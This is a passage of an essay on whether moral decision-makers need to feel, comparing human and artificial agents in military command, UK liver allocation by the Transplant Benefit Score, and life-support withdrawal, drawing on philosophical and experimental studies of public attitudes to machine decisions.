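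We can't tell from Semler's argument whether this is a good exchange. She says that the strength of our reason to prefer a human depends on how important relationships and felt responsibility are to the decision, but she doesn't say how to weigh that reason against deaths. She doesn't need to in order to answer Indifference, because Indifference is the view that we *never* have a reason to prefer the conscious agent, and even a very weak reason is enough to refute it.

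But Semler also concludes that we should not aim to build AI systems that can serve as military commanders. That conclusion needs a stronger premise, because a tie-breaker can't justify refusing to build artificial commanders if they would save many lives. Semler would have to argue either that they would never be much better than human commanders or that having a commander who can feel matters more than preventing a considerable number of deaths. She might have other reasons for caution, including her doubt that any machine will be a moral agent soon, but those don't depend on the comparison between two equally competent agents.

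One approach is to ask the soldiers what they prefer. Semler is open to the idea that the answer sometimes depends on the preferences of whoever employs the agent. She applies this to patients, some of whom may value a relationship with their doctor more than others do. It is harder to apply to an army, because a whole unit serves under one commander and its members may disagree. It is also unclear whose preferences should count. Eleanor bears the risk, but if she dies, her parents are the ones who live with the commander's remorse or lack of it, though they would surely prefer that she survive.

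The soldiers' answers would at least show how strong their preference is. If almost everyone chose a human commander at equal risk but switched at an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, Semler would have refuted Indifference without showing much about who should command. If many still chose the human at an extra risk of 1 in 500, their preference would deserve considerable respect, even from people who didn't share it.

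### Moral standing without feeling

Several of Semler's conclusions also depend on her assumption that an unconscious agent can't be wronged. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) gives a reason to doubt part of the reasoning behind this assumption. Mogensen imagines Artemis, who reflects on what she ought to do, makes reasonable judgements and acts on them, but never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. He thinks nothing can be good or bad *for* her, because whatever is good for someone must be able to move that person emotionally. On his view, she therefore can't be harmed or benefited, but others can still wrong her by interfering with her choices.

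His argument starts from how we treat each other. It would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if she never noticed, the protein did her good, and she avoided meat purely for the sake of animals. We owe her respect for her decisions, and that doesn't seem to depend on her welfare. Mogensen also thinks it would be monstrous to kill large numbers of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a small treat.

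Artemis, however, may be conscious, as the Vulcan is. Mogensen is much less sure whether a being without any experience could have the same standing. He suspects that autonomy may require consciousness, for instance because perceptual beliefs may need conscious experience to justify them. If so, Semler's artificial agent might not be autonomous in his sense. If autonomy doesn't require consciousness, he thinks giving weight only to conscious agents' choices would look rather like prejudice. But he also takes seriously the intuition that zombies don't matter morally at all.

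Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and pursuing a conception of the good, and argue that neither requires sentience. In their view, someone acts from justice if they are reliably committed to it even when breaking the rules would benefit them. Valuing other people means giving their flourishing weight for its own sake, which need not involve warm feelings. A machine without experiences could in principle do both, and they argue that it would then be a person with claims on the rest of us. They don't think any existing system qualifies.

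An opponent can say that this account was designed to settle how citizens who disagree should live together, not to show which beings matter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that one could respond by rejecting Rawls's account or by adding sentience to it, but they think a liberal would be wrong to do either. They also don't conclude that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans, since the two would differ, for example, in what it takes for them to continue to exist.

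If they are right, the moral status asymmetry shrinks or disappears. People and the artificial commander would have obligations to each other, so its relationship with Eleanor would be less unequal. We could no longer reprogram it whenever that was useful, or punish it for something it hadn't done, and it might not have to take her place on every dangerous mission. Punishing it for a real offence might become possible, if being removed from command frustrated its plans. Punishment would be more difficult on Mogensen's view, since a being that can't be harmed can't suffer a setback to its welfare.

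Semler herself points out that the affective asymmetry would remain. The commander still wouldn't be ashamed in front of Eleanor or mourn her. But Semler could no longer say that the army can't wrong the machine by turning it down for the job. The army would owe it a reason, and "you would not grieve" might be a good one only if grief mattered enough to the soldiers who would serve under the machine.

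## Allocating organs and ventilators

A soldier might want a commander who would grieve for her, but patients competing for a scarce treatment have more reason to be wary of a decision-maker who can feel, because that person may sympathize with only one of them.

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson (1995) tested whether empathy for one person leads people to treat others unjustly. Participants in one experiment learned about Sheri Summers, a suffering child on a waiting list for help. They could leave her there or move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of others with stronger claims. Those whom the experimenters induced to feel empathy for Sheri were more likely to move her.

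Sheri's need was the same whoever was deciding. The experimenters also determined who would feel empathy, so we can't explain the result by kind people both feeling more and bending more rules. Empathy itself seems to have led people to favor Sheri at the expense of whoever was ahead of her.

All the participants had ordinary feelings, however, so the experiment compares more empathy with less and is only indirect evidence about a decision-maker with none. A transplant surgeon also has training, and colleagues who might question an odd choice. The experiment shows a risk but doesn't measure how often it affects doctors' decisions.

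Compassion can also lead people to lie. Lupoli and Oveis (2017) asked participants to evaluate a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. Those who had been made to feel compassion for the writer were more likely to tell a kind lie. A doctor who feels for her patient might similarly exaggerate how ill he is on a transplant form. She would probably be more reluctant to lie than the participants were, because her lie could deprive another patient of a liver. But if she did, even an impartial formula would rank the patients wrongly, because it would use her figures.

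### Bloom's case for rational compassion

Decety (2021) accepts that empathy does a great deal to make people care about each other, but points out that we are less likely to feel it for people in a group than for a single identifiable victim. A hospital manager might be deeply moved by one girl who needs an expensive drug and hardly moved by a report that the same money would save thirty strangers. Even if her sympathy grows with the number of lives, it is a problem if it grows more slowly than that number.

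The strength of this tendency is uncertain. In the best-known experiment, people gave more money to help one named child than to help a large number described in statistics, but some attempts to replicate this have failed. Even a weak tendency would be a reason not to rely on sympathy if it can decide who gets the drug.

The psychologist Paul Bloom concludes that we should rely less on empathy and more on what he calls rational compassion, which roughly means caring about people's welfare without trying to feel their pain, and using reason to work out how to help. A rationally compassionate participant would want Sheri and the others on the list to get better, so she would leave Sheri's place on the list unchanged.

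An obvious reply is that caring about strangers is itself a feeling. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) describes empathic concern as an emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy, tenderness or compassion. He reports strong experimental support for the claim that this emotion makes people want to help that person for the person's own sake. If he is right, Bloom's ideal decision-maker does have feelings.

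The reply helps those who want a decision-maker who feels, but it also makes compassion look less safe than Bloom suggests. The paper about Sheri is subtitled *When Compassion and Justice Conflict*. Participants who felt warm concern for her without sharing her pain might still have moved her up the list. The "rational" part of rational compassion, giving equal weight to people we feel nothing for at the moment, would have protected the others on the list.

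A merely cognitive agent could do that part very well. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether it could also care. But someone can draw up a fair waiting list because she cares about everyone on it, without feeling that concern again each time she compares two patients.

### Keeping the bedside doctor out of the decision

Hospitals and transplant services already limit the influence of feeling on who gets scarce treatment. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators during a pandemic shortage give the triage decision to someone other than the doctor treating the patient. The doctor can then keep advocating for her patient without having to weigh him against a stranger.

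A triage officer can feel as much as a bedside doctor can. The guidelines only make her less likely to feel more for one patient than for another, since she hasn't been treating any of them. They don't imply that a good triage officer would be indifferent to all the patients.

Organ schemes rank patients by formula. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before 2018, livers in the UK went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and then to patients within each centre by estimated need. The national system that replaced this arrangement aims to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

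In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how the algorithm works. When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to predict how long the patient would survive with that liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's *Transplant Benefit Score*. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if she declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score.

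Somebody has to make these comparisons quickly and for many people. British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports 584 adults on the active list at the end of March 2025. No surgeon could get to know them all, and if she knew only a few, those few would have an advantage.

But the formula can only rank patients whom doctors have already put on the list. Doctors consider a candidate's psychological state and social circumstances, as well as physical condition, when deciding whom to add. A doctor's sympathy or dislike could still affect that decision, and the formula would never rank the patients the doctor had turned away.

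### What one vivid appeal can cost

The following numbers are invented. Four patients need a liver, and only two livers will arrive in time to help any of them.

| Patient | Expected years of life without a transplant | Expected years with one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Beth | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Carl | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Dina | 3 | 7 | 4 |

If the hospital ranks the patients by expected gain, Amir and Beth get the livers, for a total of 21 expected years of life. Suppose Dina's daughter then sends the surgeon a beautifully written letter and a photograph of Dina with her grandchildren, and the surgeon moves Dina to the top. Dina and Amir now get the livers, for a total of 16 expected years, five fewer than under the original ranking.

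Moving Dina up means that Beth doesn't get a liver. Amir still gets one, and Carl wasn't going to get one anyway. Beth may also have grandchildren, but the surgeon hasn't seen a photograph of them and may not even realise that Beth lost her place to Dina.

The letter might instead contain something the formula had missed, such as that Dina has an unusual form of the disease and would gain 14 years rather than 4. Giving livers to her and Amir would then gain 26 years, five more than the original ranking. If the surgeon moved Dina up without checking, she would gain five years when the letter was right and lose five when it was merely touching, so she would need to be right more than half the time for the policy to gain any years. If she checked the medical claim first, she could keep most of the benefit without the losses, and she wouldn't need to be moved by the photograph to do that.

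### How the UK score disadvantaged younger patients

A formula can also favour the wrong patients, and its mistake affects thousands of people instead of one. The Transplant Benefit Score favours older patients, though we might expect it to favour the young because it measures how much longer someone would live with a new liver.

The reason is that the score counts survival only over the next five years. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose this period because they had no data for a longer one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman of 30 would live for three years without a transplant and forty with one, while a man of 65 would live for one year without and twelve with. She would gain 37 years and he would gain 11. But within the first five years, she would gain only two and he four, so he would get the liver.

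Researchers found the same pattern when they modelled the scores of patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Without a transplant, the typical patient aged 60 or over was predicted to live 263 days, compared with 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, both groups were predicted to live just under 1,600 days, close to the five-year maximum. The older patients' typical score was therefore nearly twice as high, even though the two groups were equally ill by standard measures.

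PSC Support's *NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, quotes another finding, that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the transplant list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

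A patient group had warned officials about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It pointed out that the limit underestimated what young people stood to gain, and that they had not yet had the chance to live their lives. The limit stayed in the formula, including in the developers' 2022 revision.

Much of the later pressure came from Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation, recount that she discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how much her age counted against her. Her doctors could not override the score,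 and she had nowhere to appeal.

Harrison also co-wrote *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), which described a different fault. The formula predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For its first three years, the scheme rarely gave livers to patients with cancer. The 2022 revision was meant to correct this. NHS Blood and Transplant records a further change in May 2023, when the people monitoring the scheme stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

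In the scheme's defence, deaths on the waiting list fell after it began, and death rates became more equal across age groups. A reader who commented on the article by Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the old system had used a statistical rule too, and that any system short of livers needs some rule. Narayanan and colleagues agree that the new system saved more lives, but suspect it did so by judging urgency better and matching patients across the whole country. If they are right, the service could count more than five years of benefit without losing those gains.

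An official review followed, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute (*Your voice matters*, 2025). According to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*, the review recommended that the revised scheme not use age. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it was beginning.

Removing age from the formula may not be enough. In the example, the man of 65 came before the woman of 30 because she was likely to survive longer without a transplant. A formula that didn't include her age could still predict this from her blood tests, and the five-year limit would still leave out most of what she stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer to collect better data, or to adjust the formula so that the ages of those who get livers match what society considers fair.

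The people who designed the scheme could all feel, and they were trying to save lives, but they still left the limit in place after patients had warned them about it. They lacked a reason to look at the problem again, or perhaps a vivid sense of how much was at stake for the young, and Meredith had both because she might die.

Meredith's case is therefore better evidence for listening to patients than for choosing a ranker who can feel. A merely cognitive agent that understood what the score was for could have noticed the difference between benefits over five years and benefits over a lifetime. The formula was not a moral agent of any kind and had no way to check whether it was measuring the right thing. A surgeon who felt sorry for Meredith but had to follow the same formula would still offer the liver to someone else.

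### Writing the rule, applying it and granting exceptions

Someone has to write the rule for allocating donor livers, a person or a machine has to apply it, and someone may have to decide when to make an exception. The ability to feel could be useful for one of these tasks and harmful for another.

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what it is for. If patients are ranked by expected gain, Amir and Beth get the two livers, and the total gain is 21 years of life. If the most urgent cases come first, Amir and Carl get them, because each has only a year to live, and the total gain is 19 years. Someone who knows this might still reasonably give up the two extra years to help the people who will die soonest.

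Narayanan and colleagues worry that formulas can settle such questions without debate. Years of life are easy to add up, so a service looking for a formula may end up maximising them. It is much harder to put a number on whether a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim than one who drank heavily, or on a donor's wish to help someone in her own community. And adjusting the years for quality of life can give disabled people lower priority.

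The ability to feel could help here. Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, told PSC Support that their time on the waiting list was "years lost" and that they were "just existing". Someone who has lost years to an illness may see at once why those years should count in allocation, while a committee looking only at survival might not think to ask about them. An unfeeling agent could also learn this by reading what the patients wrote. But it would still have to decide how much two years of such waiting matter compared with an extra year of life, and on Véliz's view it would be poorly placed to judge that.

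Sympathy is also less dangerous when we are writing a rule, because we don't know which people will benefit. A committee member who is moved by young people dying can only help young patients in general. She can still be partial, for example if her own son has liver disease or if one patient group tells better stories. But the rest of the committee can hear her argument, and patients can object to the rule before it affects them.

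Applying the rule is the part of the work where a decision-maker who can feel seems least needed, unless patients value having one for its own sake. If the rule already sets out what counts and the figures are correct, a surgeon who feels sympathy for Dina will either follow the ranking anyway or be wrong to override it. A computer is also faster and doesn't get tired.

Exceptions are harder. A doctor who is upset about a patient may realise that the formula has overlooked something, and she may be the only person who knows him well enough to see it. But her distress could just as easily come from his resemblance to her father. It gives her a reason to investigate, and the decision to raise his priority should depend on what she finds.

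In the United States, transplant programmes can ask for an "exception" score when they think a patient's ordinary score is misleading. The doctor who knows the patient makes the case, and separate reviewers decide. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network's *Review of National Liver Review Board Diagnoses and Update to Alcohol-Associated Diagnoses* describes written guidance for these reviewers.

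Even with written guidance, reviewers can disagree. OPTN (2025) summarises a meeting where a subcommittee considered a complaint about patients who register at two transplant programmes and get a different exception score at each. The complainant wanted scores to depend on the risk of illness and death, regardless of the programme or reviewers. If two patients have the same liver disease and the same prospects, one shouldn't have a better chance because a more sympathetic panel read her file.

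A reviewer can check her sympathy by asking whether she would make the same exception for every patient with the same medical facts. If Dina's disease makes the formula underestimate her benefit, it will do the same to other people with that disease, including those whose families haven't written letters. The service should then change the rule or give all of them extra points, as PSC Support proposes for patient groups that the new liver scheme might disadvantage. If the reviewer would make the exception only for Dina, she is probably responding to the daughter's letter rather than the medical facts.

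This gives the reviewers good reason to keep away from the patient's bedside and to explain their decisions in writing, but it doesn't require them to be unfeeling. A machine might do their job well if it could recognise a medical fact that nobody had anticipated. If it could only reapply the existing formula, it would be useless to someone like Meredith, whose complaint was about the formula.

### Would the public accept a machine?

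Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, investigated when people in the UK would let a computer program rank patients. They first asked 50 people to describe in their own words what humans and programs would do well. Seventeen mentioned empathy, compassion or emotion as a strength of human clinicians. But when they asked what would put participants off using a program, only two mentioned a lack of these qualities, while sixteen mentioned communication and ten mentioned accuracy or errors.

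In a later study, 300 people judged imaginary centres that made waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. Half judged centres run by staff, and half judged centres run by programs. Each centre had one to five stars for avoiding errors, avoiding bias, intelligence and communication, and emotional experience. Participants rated how appropriate it was for the centre to decide on a five-point scale.

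An extra star for avoiding errors raised the rating by 0.40 points, almost three times the 0.14 points for emotional experience. The increase was 0.31 for avoiding bias and 0.22 for intelligence and communication. Participants preferred human staff overall, but a program with four stars for avoiding errors or bias and three for everything else was at least as acceptable as staff with three stars throughout. An otherwise average program with five stars for emotional experience was still less acceptable than those staff.

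Rolison and colleagues then asked 153 people to compare programs and staff directly. When the two performed equally well, people slightly preferred the staff, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. When the program was better at avoiding errors, avoiding bias or making intelligent decisions, they preferred it. Another 310 people made the same comparison, some told that the centre had to follow strict rules and the rest that it had to write its own. The researchers expected people to prefer humans more strongly when the centre wrote its own rules, but the type of rules made no significant difference.

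This fits the view that feeling is a tie-breaker. People prefer humans when everything else is equal, but many will give up that preference for fewer mistakes. By contrast, in earlier research the paper describes, people preferred a doctor even when they knew a program performed better overall. They worried the program would overlook what was unique about them. Telling people exactly what a program does better may make them more willing to accept it.

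But the experiments can't show that people want someone who *feels*. The comparisons between equally good programs and staff left out emotional experience, so participants may have preferred the staff because they were familiar or easier to hold to account. Participants also found it implausible that a program could have emotions, which may be why giving it five stars for emotional experience had so little effect. And waiting longer for physiotherapy is very different from dying without a liver. People might insist that a human allocate livers, or they might care even more about avoiding mistakes. Their general dislike of leaving moral decisions to machines suggests they would insist on a human, but these experiments didn't test that.

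### Danaher on the burden of choosing

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines could spare people from having to make tragic choices. Although he had earlier warned of a retribution gap, he now thinks it is sometimes good that nobody is responsible for what a machine decides.

His argument concerns tragic choices, such as when a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. One response is that she has no duty to save both, because no one can have a duty to do the impossible. Another is that she should calculate which choice saves more years of healthy life, and that after choosing she owes the other patient nothing.

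Danaher thinks neither response removes the difficulty. He borrows a comparison from Bernard Williams, who thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires rather than between beliefs. If I believe I got married on a Friday and discover it was a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York and I choose Aruba, I may still want to be in New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves the younger patient may have chosen correctly and still feel that she has failed the older one.

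Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. We can convince ourselves that nothing was lost, which is comforting but false. We can accept responsibility and live with the guilt, though other people may then punish us for a choice that had no good answer. Or we can let someone else decide, as two farmers might if they asked an arbitrator to settle how to divide a field. But the burden then falls on the arbitrator. Facebook's human moderators look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to, and many suffer for it.

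A machine that feels nothing could decide without suffering. Danaher counts this as a reason to use one, which is almost the reverse of Semler's argument about Eleanor's commander. She objects to using a machine because it can't feel the weight of a decision. Danaher's argument applies only if the choice is really tragic, the machine is reliable and takes account of the competing claims, and people still make enough moral decisions of their own to stay good at making them. It also wouldn't apply to a machine that could suffer.

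Tossing a coin could spare the doctor from having to choose, and Danaher accepts this for two patients with equal claims. But when the claims differ, or when a health service has to divide its budget among dozens of treatments, we want something that can weigh them. A coin would give Dina the same chance of a liver as Amir, who would gain three times as many years from it.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection. He argues that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for the result. If a hospital's managers would be responsible if they divided the budget themselves, he doesn't see why letting a machine do it should excuse them. Danaher replies that the decision to use a machine can be blameless even when the choice it makes is tragic, just as the farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator whatever he decides. He also doubts that anyone should have to answer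 for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether a person or a machine makes it.

This reply is convincing for Danaher's doctor. It would be cruel to blame her for the older patient's death, and it isn't obvious that he would have wanted her to feel guilty. The reply is less convincing for the people who design a system. The five-year limit in the liver score was a convenient way to measure benefit, but it measured the wrong thing. This was a mistake, not a tragic choice between young and old. Someone had to answer for it and correct it, and a service that treated every disappointing result as a tragedy might never have looked for it.

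Danaher recognises that companies and officials could use machines to avoid responsibility, and he wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. But he also suggests we may sometimes prefer an opaque system, because a clear formula lets us see exactly whom we have sacrificed, which makes the choice harder to bear. Sparing decision-makers that distress could harm patients. Meredith couldn't challenge the score until she found a calculator that let her see what it did. If the formula had stayed obscure, the developers might have felt better, but she would have gone on waiting without knowing why.

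Someone might agree with all this and still think that a person should feel the loss each decision causes, even when the decision is correct. Suppose Amir and Beth get the two livers and Carl dies. On this view, someone should be troubled by his death, because he had a strong claim to a liver, and a hospital that merely recorded his death would be treating him as if he hadn't mattered.

That is a good reason for someone to mourn Carl, but it doesn't have to be the person who ranked the patients. The doctor who looked after him can grieve for him, explain to his family why he didn't get a liver, and listen if they are angry. She can do this with a clear conscience because she didn't choose Beth over him. Hospitals that separate triage from bedside care already divide the work this way. If a machine took over the ranking, Carl would still have a doctor who was sorry that he died, but her feelings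 for him would no longer affect Beth's chances.

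## Withdrawing life support

Andy has been in a coma since a road accident five years ago. A ventilator keeps him alive, and he will probably never regain consciousness. He can't say what he wants, so someone else has to decide whether to switch the ventilator off. Suppose no other patient needs his bed, so nobody has to weigh his life against a stranger's.

Andy's case comes from *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), in which Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight experiments. The doctor who decides is human in some versions and artificial in others. Either doctor has to predict whether Andy will wake up, judge what he would want, and reach a decision with his family. A machine may do one of these tasks well and another badly.

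### Will he wake up?

Andy's chance of waking doesn't depend on how anyone feels about him. A doctor who has looked after him for years may overestimate it because she hopes he will recover, while a system trained on data from thousands of similar patients has no hopes of its own to bias its estimate.

The system could still be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose hospitals usually switch off the ventilator when a brain scan shows a certain kind of damage. Nearly all patients with that damage will then die, and a system trained on their records will rate the damage as hopeless, even though some of them might have woken up if doctors had waited. A doctor who trained in the same hospitals could easily make the same mistake. Both need better records, and feeling more for Andy would not provide them.

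The purpose of the prediction also matters. Laakasuo and colleagues quote developers who say that predicting deaths can help a hospital make the best use of its resources and can give families another opinion about ending a life. Andy's sister might trust a forecast less if she knew the hospital had bought the system to free up beds.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle what to do. If Andy has a 2% chance of waking with severe brain damage, one person in his position would want to take that chance and another would dread it.

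### What would he want?

The decision is easier if Andy wrote down his wishes before the accident. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 1995 Canadian survey about a patient who was unlikely to recover and could no longer decide for himself. In the survey, 88% of people approved of withdrawing treatment if the patient had left a living will, compared with 76% if his family asked for it.

Many people leave no such instructions. Doctors then usually ask the family what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgement*. Andy's sister may remember what he said when their grandfather was dying. But relatives often guess wrongly, because few families discuss comas in any detail and people easily assume that a relative wants what they would want themselves. Her love for him can also mislead her into saying that he would want to go on, because she can't bear to lose him, or to stop,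 because she can't bear to see him like this.

Being asked to decide is also a burden on relatives. Those who agree to end treatment can feel guilty for years, even if they are fairly sure they did what the patient wanted.

Bioethicists have therefore proposed *patient preference predictors*. A simple one would use surveys of people similar to Andy, in age and religion for example, to estimate what he would choose. A more personal one could learn from his messages and past medical decisions. Either might spare his sister some of the burden, or at least give her a check on her judgement.

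Such a predictor could be right more often than the family and still not be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 patients like Andy would want the ventilator off and 20 would want it on. A crude predictor that answers "off" for everyone is right about 80 patients. Relatives, who judge each patient separately, are right about 62 of the 80 and 13 of the 20, or 75 in total. But the predictor is wrong about all 20 patients who would want the ventilator on, while the relatives are wrong about 7 of them.

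| | Correct answers | Ventilator off, though the patient wanted it on | Ventilator on, though the patient wanted it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Relatives | 75 | 7 | 18 |

The predictor makes fewer mistakes, but every one of them ends the life of someone who wanted to live. If that mistake is more than about 1.4 times as bad as keeping someone on a ventilator against his wishes, relying on the relatives would be better. A more sophisticated predictor might make fewer mistakes of both kinds than the relatives do, but this would be hard to prove. Researchers can compare its predictions with what healthy people say they would want in a coma, but they can't ask Andy, who might have changed his mind since he was healthy.

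A doctor who feels might not do better at this task than a merely cognitive agent. She can imagine lying there for years, but she would learn only what *she* would want. If she hates depending on other people, she may assume that Andy would too. Véliz could answer that a being that has never dreaded anything can't understand why he might dread this. But a machine could learn of his dread from his sister without sharing it, and it would have no dread of its own to confuse with his.

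### Do people object when a machine switches off the ventilator?

In their first two experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues gave Andy's story to 628 English speakers and 301 Czech speakers. Participants read that a human or robot doctor had either switched the ventilator off or kept it on. They then judged the decision by rating statements, such as that the doctor "did what was right", from 1 to 7.

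When the doctor switched the ventilator off, the English speakers' approval was 0.76 points higher for the human than for the robot, and the Czech speakers' was 0.52 points higher. When the doctor kept it on, neither group's approval differed significantly between the two. The researchers call this pattern an *asymmetry effect* because people judge some decisions, but not others, differently depending on who makes them. The effect is modest, since the interaction between the kind of doctor and the kind of decision accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

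The next three experiments divided the work between an adviser, who recommended switching the ventilator off, and a doctor, who decided. Among 285 Finnish speakers, approval was 0.57 points higher when both were human than in the two arrangements with an AI adviser, one with a human doctor and one with a robot. Among 401 English speakers, the difference was 0.77 points. The third experiment, with 1,154 people, added a human adviser with a robot doctor. Approval of switching the ventilator off again fell as machines took over more of the work, and was 0.63 points lower for the all-machine team than for the all-human one, while approval of keeping it on did not change.

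If people disapprove of a machine's part in withdrawing life support even when it only gives advice, leaving the final decision to a doctor may not be enough to reassure families.

### When the patient asks to die

In the fourth experiment, 830 people read about an elderly patient who was conscious, terminally ill and suffocating, and who repeatedly asked his doctor to help him. The doctor, again a human or a robot, either never put the patient on a respirator, took him off one, gave him pain relief that also killed him, or deliberately ended his life with drugs.

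Laakasuo and colleagues say in their summary of this experiment that the asymmetry disappeared in active euthanasia, including when the patient demanded it, but their detailed results differ. Overall, approval was 0.43 points higher for the human doctor. The difference was significant for withholding the respirator, for the dangerous pain relief and for the deliberate killing. Taking the patient off the respirator was the only case with no significant difference.

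Even there, the gap may not have disappeared. The estimate was 0.29 points in the human's favour (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70), a range that includes both zero and a gap as large as the one among the Czech speakers. In their original analysis, the researchers also did not find that the size of the gap depended significantly on what the doctor did. They then dropped one of the six statements from their measure because the answers to it followed an odd pattern, so the finer comparisons need repeating.

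It would make sense for the patient's request to matter, because if he asks to come off the respirator, the doctor no longer has to guess what he wants, and a machine can obey a clear request as well as a person can. Laakasuo and colleagues also cite earlier work on forced medication, in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient against his will but tolerated a robot only if it respected his refusal. Perhaps people are willing to let a machine carry out a patient's wishes but not override or guess them. That doesn't explain why they still preferred a human to give the lethal drugs, which the patient had also requested.

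### Competence and explanations

The gap may exist because people think robots are worse doctors. In the fifth experiment, 1,089 people were told that the doctor either worked with great precision and was praised by colleagues, or kept making mistakes. When the human and the robot were both described as highly competent, approval of switching off the ventilator was only 0.15 points higher for the human, and the difference was not significant. This is the main evidence that perceived incompetence explains part of the gap.

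But approval of keeping the ventilator *on* was now 0.47 points higher for the competent human than for the competent robot, although the earlier experiments had found no difference. If people objected to the robot only because they doubted its competence, assuring them of it should have removed the original gap without creating this new one.

The sixth experiment tested whether people approve more of a machine's decision when its method can be explained. All 1,097 participants read about a competent artificial doctor that switched off the ventilator. It used either a method that is easy to describe, such as a decision tree, or one that isn't, such as a deep neural network. Its past accuracy ranged from 77% to 97%. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the method was explainable, but this accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. The researchers estimate that an extra 12 percentage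 points of accuracy would make up for an unexplainable method.

This experiment didn't include a human doctor, so it can't show how much of the preference for humans is due to explanations. It also tested a rather narrow kind of explanation. Andy's sister probably wants to know why the doctor thinks Andy won't wake up, and why that is a reason to let him die, rather than how a decision tree works. Laakasuo and colleagues describe interviews in which 30 physicians were unwilling to accept a machine's decision without understanding the reasons for it, and wanted doctors to have the final say.

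The experiments that compared humans with machines showed the same overall pattern when pooled. In standardised units, where 0 is the average rating, approval of ending life was 0.24 when only humans were involved and −0.08 when a machine took part. However, the researchers ask readers to treat all eight experiments as exploratory, because none of the hypotheses they registered in advance held up consistently.

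They also discuss a simple explanation of the main result. If we keep the ventilator on, we can still change our minds, but if we switch it off, a man who might have woken will be dead. The less we trust the doctor, the safer it seems to wait, so people could object to the robot switching off the ventilator without caring whether it feels anything. This explanation fits the early experiments well but not the fifth, in which people were less happy for the competent robot to keep the ventilator on than for the competent human to do so.

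### Is it because machines lack a mind?

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray give an explanation that has more to do with feeling. They distinguish two parts of having a mind. *Agency* is the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions, and *experience* is the ability to feel things such as pain and fear. If people think moral decisions require both, they will be reluctant to let machines make them.

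One of their nine studies was about a medical emergency. A car has hit a boy named Jason, and he will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Either a human, Dr Jones, or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. Participants rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the choice, giving Dr Jones 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91 on a five-point scale.

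They also thought that HealthComp had much less agency than Dr Jones (2.31 against 4.10 out of 5) and almost no experience (1.12 against 3.96). Once Bigman and Gray controlled for both ratings, whether the decision-maker was a doctor or a computer no longer made a significant difference. The objection to HealthComp therefore seemed to come from the belief that it could not fully think or feel.

The story encouraged that belief by describing HealthComp as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and Dr Jones as having a great capacity for it. In a later study about a military strike, Bigman and Gray left such descriptions out and got similar results. A bigger problem is that participants rated the machine's mind and its right to decide in the same sitting, so someone angry about Jason's death might have given HealthComp low ratings on both.

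A more informative test is to change how much the machine seems to feel and see whether people object less. Bigman and Gray tried this, and the aversion did not fall. It did fall when they made the machine seem more expert, but only when they made its advantage over humans very obvious. It also fell when the machine was limited to giving advice, whereas in Andy's case people approved less even when a machine only advised.

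This difference may arise partly because the researchers asked different questions. Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should be the one to decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether the decision was right. Andy's sister might think that a robot shouldn't decide about her brother and still be relieved that it kept him alive. But if a perceived lack of mind lowered approval of everything a machine decides, it should also have lowered approval of keeping the ventilator on, and in most of the experiments it didn't.

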